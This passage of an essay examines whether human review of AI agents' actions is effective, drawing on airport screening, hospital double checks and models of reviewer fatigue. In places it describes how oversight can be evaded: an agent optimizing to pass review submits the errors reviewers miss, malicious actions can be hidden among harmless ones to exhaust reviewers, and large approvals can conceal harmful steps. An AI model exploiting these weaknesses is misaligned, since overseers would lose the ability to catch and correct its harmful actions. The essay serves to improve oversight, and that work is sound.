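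In the earlier signal-detection example, liability can change how readily the finance manager refuses payments, but not how well the manager can tell bad payments from sound ones. If the manager bore the company's full loss from a missed error, instead of a tenth of it, the best threshold for refusing would shift and the catch rate would rise from 4% to 69%. That increase is the case for liability, but at the new threshold the manager would also refuse about 31% of sound payments. If the company then punished needless refusals ten times as severely, the best threshold would return to where it started and the catch rate would fall back to 4%.

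Personal liability therefore makes most sense for someone who has the information to recognise an error, the time to look for it and the freedom to refuse without being punished. The manager who rejects 700 applicants at a glance lacks the time, and Poland's clerks felt they lacked the freedom. In such jobs, holding the employer liable is more likely to help, because the employer sets the workload, chooses the software and decides what happens to people who refuse.

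## How to tell effective involvement from nominal involvement

One way an employer can test a human check is to imagine replacing the person with a program that approves every request. The person's involvement is effective to the degree that the outcomes would change. If they would stay the same, the involvement is nominal, however long each review takes.

To be effective, a person's involvement must also improve outcomes. A manager who refuses payments at random changes many outcomes, but delays far more sound payments than harmful ones. A fair comparison weighs the harm the person prevents against the sound requests they refuse and the time they spend.

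The test can also underrate a reviewer, because people behave differently when they expect a check. If staff know that the finance manager calls suppliers to check invoices, they may never submit a false one, leaving the manager almost nothing to refuse. Replacing the manager with automatic approval would then change little in the first week but a great deal once staff noticed. The test therefore has to assume that the replacement lasts long enough for everyone to adapt, including an AI agent that learns from refusals.

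### Four conditions, and a manager who meets three

The replacement test shows whether a person makes a difference, but not why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough to see the risk and to know what would reduce it;
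- self-control, meaning that the person can choose an action and carry it out, which requires being alert and able to stay alert;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do what the role exists for.

A stop button that doesn't work gives the operator no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a pseudo-option. A button that would halt a whole production line is a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an operator who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent an accident doesn't deserve the blame for it.

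The fourth condition can be hard to check. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a personnel manager uses software to choose whom to interview and must also make sure it treats applicants fairly. Suppose the manager can overrule the software, reads every application, is well rested and works honestly. The manager's main job is to invite the best candidates, but the only way to correct an unfair ranking may be to invite people who look weaker on paper. The manager will then tend to leave the ranking alone.

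This manager would probably notice if the software ranked an unqualified applicant first, so replacing the manager with automatic approval would make the company's hiring worse. But the change would make little difference to applicants whom the software had rejected unfairly. A company therefore has to decide which harm the person is there to prevent before applying the replacement test.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. This makes the conditions slightly circular, since after any missed error one can say the reviewer didn't know enough. The conditions are better for finding what to repair than for proving that a check works.

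*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a similar list that is easier to quantify. In it, effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Suppose 80% of harmful requests show some sign of the problem, the reviewer notices half of those, and 90% of refusals come in time. The check then prevents 36% of the harm. Even a reviewer who noticed every visible sign could prevent only 72%, so to prevent more, the company would have to improve what the reviewer sees.

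### What the usual measures miss

Companies mostly measure what their software already records, such as how many requests a reviewer approves. The table shows four reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 97% | 30 | 0 |
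| Is right about half of the refusals | 97% | 15 | 15 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 |

Three of the reviewers approve requests at the same rate, which is also the rate Anthropic reports for permission prompts, but one of them stops every harmful request and another stops almost none.

Review time is no better, because a reviewer can open a request, do something else, and click "approve" four minutes later. The number of overrides is slightly harder to fake, but a reviewer can raise it by refusing a few harmless requests. Once an employer rewards either number, reviewers have a reason to produce it without reviewing requests properly.

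Measures of speed can also displace measures of quality. Roering (2015) told a US Senate committee that airport security managers tracked passengers' waiting times every day and listed them first on their dashboard. Tests of whether officers could find weapons and explosives had no performance target, and some officers might never face a covert test.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, time per request, override rates and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. Only the last measure compares the reviewer's answer with a known correct answer.

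### Planted errors

Many airports already measure their security officers this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). This gives officers feedback on their performance that they would otherwise lack because real bombs are so rare. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many planted images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

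At the European airport in the study, officers found 88% of the planted images. This may overstate how many real threats they would find, because some planted images look unrealistic. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% for images with a bag.

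Even if officers had found every unrealistic image, they would still have had to find about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. So visible flaws can't explain most of the score, although a terrorist might hide a bomb better than the software does. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores are still useful for comparing officers, since those who find more planted images also do better in a separate certification test.

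Covert tests, in which somebody carries a forbidden object through the checkpoint, look more realistic but are hard to keep secret. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office, describes how a contractor repeated, at 40 airports, the kind of test that local staff had been running. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance. Early findings pointed to trouble keeping the local tests covert, because airports struggled to find people to play passengers whom the officers wouldn't recognise. The gap between the two sets of results shrank after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers.

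In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports in the American planted-image programme submitted no results, and some had switched the system off because it didn't work with their new X-ray machines. GAO pointed out that without complete data, the agency couldn't be sure that officers who needed retraining were getting it.

Planted images also test only the person at the screen. In 2015, government auditors with no special training tested whole checkpoints at eight American airports. Roth (2015), the inspector general in charge, called the results "disappointing and troubling" in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*. The failures involved equipment and procedures as well as people, which is why a company should test the whole path that a harmful request takes. For the same reason, and because the scores are secret, the results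 don't give a catch rate for the officers.

Researchers have used planted errors to study people who work with AI agents. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts sort 25 reported emails each, and some of the analysts could see an AI agent's verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, and the researchers needed errors to measure whether it made analysts less careful. They therefore added a malicious email with a false "safe" verdict and a harmless one with a false "malicious" verdict to each analyst's queue.

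One planted error of each kind can give a usable average for a large group of reviewers, but it reveals little about any one of them. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%, but reviewing each planted error takes time away from real requests.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it measures. In the earlier signal-detection example, the more skilled reviewer caught 44% of errors when one request in 500 was wrong and 84% when one in 50 was. A company could get the same improvement by planting enough errors to raise the rate from one in 500 to one in 50, as long as reviewers cared as much about missing a planted error as a real one. But they would also refuse about 16% of sound requests instead of 1.6%. Airports plant images partly to increase vigilance, an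 effect that probably lasts only as long as the planting does.

A more serious limit is that planted errors differ from errors that an optimizer selects. An agent that submits whichever draft is most likely to pass will end up submitting the kinds of errors the reviewer misses, while the company's security team may plant other kinds. A reviewer could therefore catch 95% of the planted errors and almost none of the selected ones.

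Better test cases reduce this gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests drawing some cases from past activity, giving people plenty of time to establish the right answers, and then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. A company could also have a second AI agent search for harmful requests that reviewers approve. In either case, the system must not carry out the planted requests. Anthropic used this safeguard to keep its testers' approvals from doing damage.

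### Second checks that aren't independent

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether adding another person helps. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a study in Australia in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses during everyday practice. Reviewers who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records.

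Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a full double check for 93.5% of these, so an audit would have found high compliance. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when one was done, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to measure how well independent checking works.

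The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. People may check more thoughtfully when they decide a dose deserves it, but more careful nurses may also have chosen to check more often. The range for the required checks also includes a 29% reduction, so the study doesn't establish that voluntary checks work better than required ones.

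Other evidence is mixed. PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* summarises a systematic review that found only one high-quality study with fewer errors after double-checking, and none with less harm to patients. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors, found that they were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. The audit looked only at errors that had occurred, so it can't show how many the checks prevented.

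Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes the second signature as "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and nurses often knew both the medicine and the patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Nurses become habituated because this is usually true.

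*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an independent check as one in which the second nurse starts from the original order and compares it with the prepared medicine, without first hearing what the other nurse found. By this standard, a finance manager who reads only the AI agent's summary is doing a primed check, because the manager learns the supposed answer from the agent being checked. A second manager who reads the same summary adds little. In an independent check, the manager would start from the contract and the supplier's bank details in the company's own records, and read the agent's account afterwards.

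People can also find errors without following the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants typically detected or avoided six of eight problems but performed only one of the seven steps of a double check. A hospital that recorded only completed steps would have greatly underestimated how well they handled the hazards. They may do less well on an ordinary shift, though, because people in a simulation probably expect to find something wrong.

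### Attention as a budget

Each check also uses up attention that the reviewer may need later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a guard program that sends a person five of an agent's actions a day for review with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer who receives five hundred may be clicking "approve" by routine when a dangerous action arrives, even though the second program appears safer.

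Turan models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews and then tires. Each further review lowers the probability of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action in 25th place, but has a 60% chance of catching it in 45th place and a 20% chance in 65th. Removing 20 routine requests from the front of the queue can therefore help more than any improvement to the prompt.

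To test different policies, Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard sent everything above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The table shows the results, counting actions that needed approval or blocking as dangerous.

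| Reviews before the person tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the person everything is worse than sending about two thirds. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

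The actions, labels and risk scores are real data, but no human reviewer took part. Turan states that the pattern follows from assuming a reviewer who tires, and calls for a study to measure how fast people actually tire. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break.

Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits the idea that attention falls. But they caught only about 17% even when fresh, which doesn't fit the assumption that reviewers start out perfect. If reviewers start at that rate, sending them fewer requests can at best restore it. Raising it further requires better information or a stronger reason to refuse.

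Turan also measured agreement about risk among three reviewers, all played by a language model: a cautious person, a pragmatic one and a compliance-minded one. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, this is weak evidence of how much people would disagree. If people differ anything like this much, they will also disagree about which refusals count as improvements in the replacement test, so planted errors need answers that nearly everyone accepts.

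The amount of human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

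People at AI companies already review only a tiny share of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged records and a far smaller share of all records. Even careful readers can't catch errors that the monitors don't pass on. To measure how well the monitors and readers together catch errors, the company would have to plant some in the agents' ordinary work before the monitors see it.

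### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most proposed remedies come from other fields. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on AI oversight consists mainly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work.

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions is the remedy with the most evidence from AI agents, though that evidence is mixed. It should save attention and let reviewers see how the steps fit together. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but often because they want something done differently. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions a model had flagged as doubtful did no better than people who decided on every action, but there were only 18 actions, so there was little fatigue to relieve. A larger decision also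 makes it easier for an agent to hide a harmful step.

People check advice more independently if they record their own view before seeing it. The evidence comes from medicine and simulated legal judgements, and Mitchell and colleagues propose applying the idea to agents. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think first seems to reduce the influence of a system's answer, but also makes them like the system less. The method suits some approvals better than others. A finance manager can look up what the company owes before opening the agent's request, but a programmer can hardly form a view about a command before seeing it. Where the method fits, the company can also use the recorded views to see how often the agent changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

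Rotation replaces a tired reviewer with a fresh one. In Turan's model with C at 25, one person who reviews 100 actions catches about 56% of the dangerous ones on average, while four people who review 25 each catch them all. Real gains would be much smaller, since fresh reviewers also miss things. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that rotation could help with agents, but nobody in that study rotated. A new reviewer also doesn't know what the agent did earlier, so they may miss a dangerous sequence of steps that each look harmless.

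A limit on each reviewer's workload addresses the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum and, when requests exceed it, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, so that reviewers don't have to read faster. The proposal has not been tested, and it slows down work that the company bought the agents to speed up.

Separating the approver from those who gain is meant to secure fitting intentions. The evidence for it again comes from other fields, and some of it is indirect. Factory managers who profit from faster production often tolerate bypassed machine guards, and American airports got worse results when an outside contractor tested their officers. But separation can go too far. Anthropic's testers had nothing to gain or lose from the dangerous command, and most of them approved it. The approver should be independent of whoever gains from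 approval but still have a reason to care about the damage a wrong approval would do.
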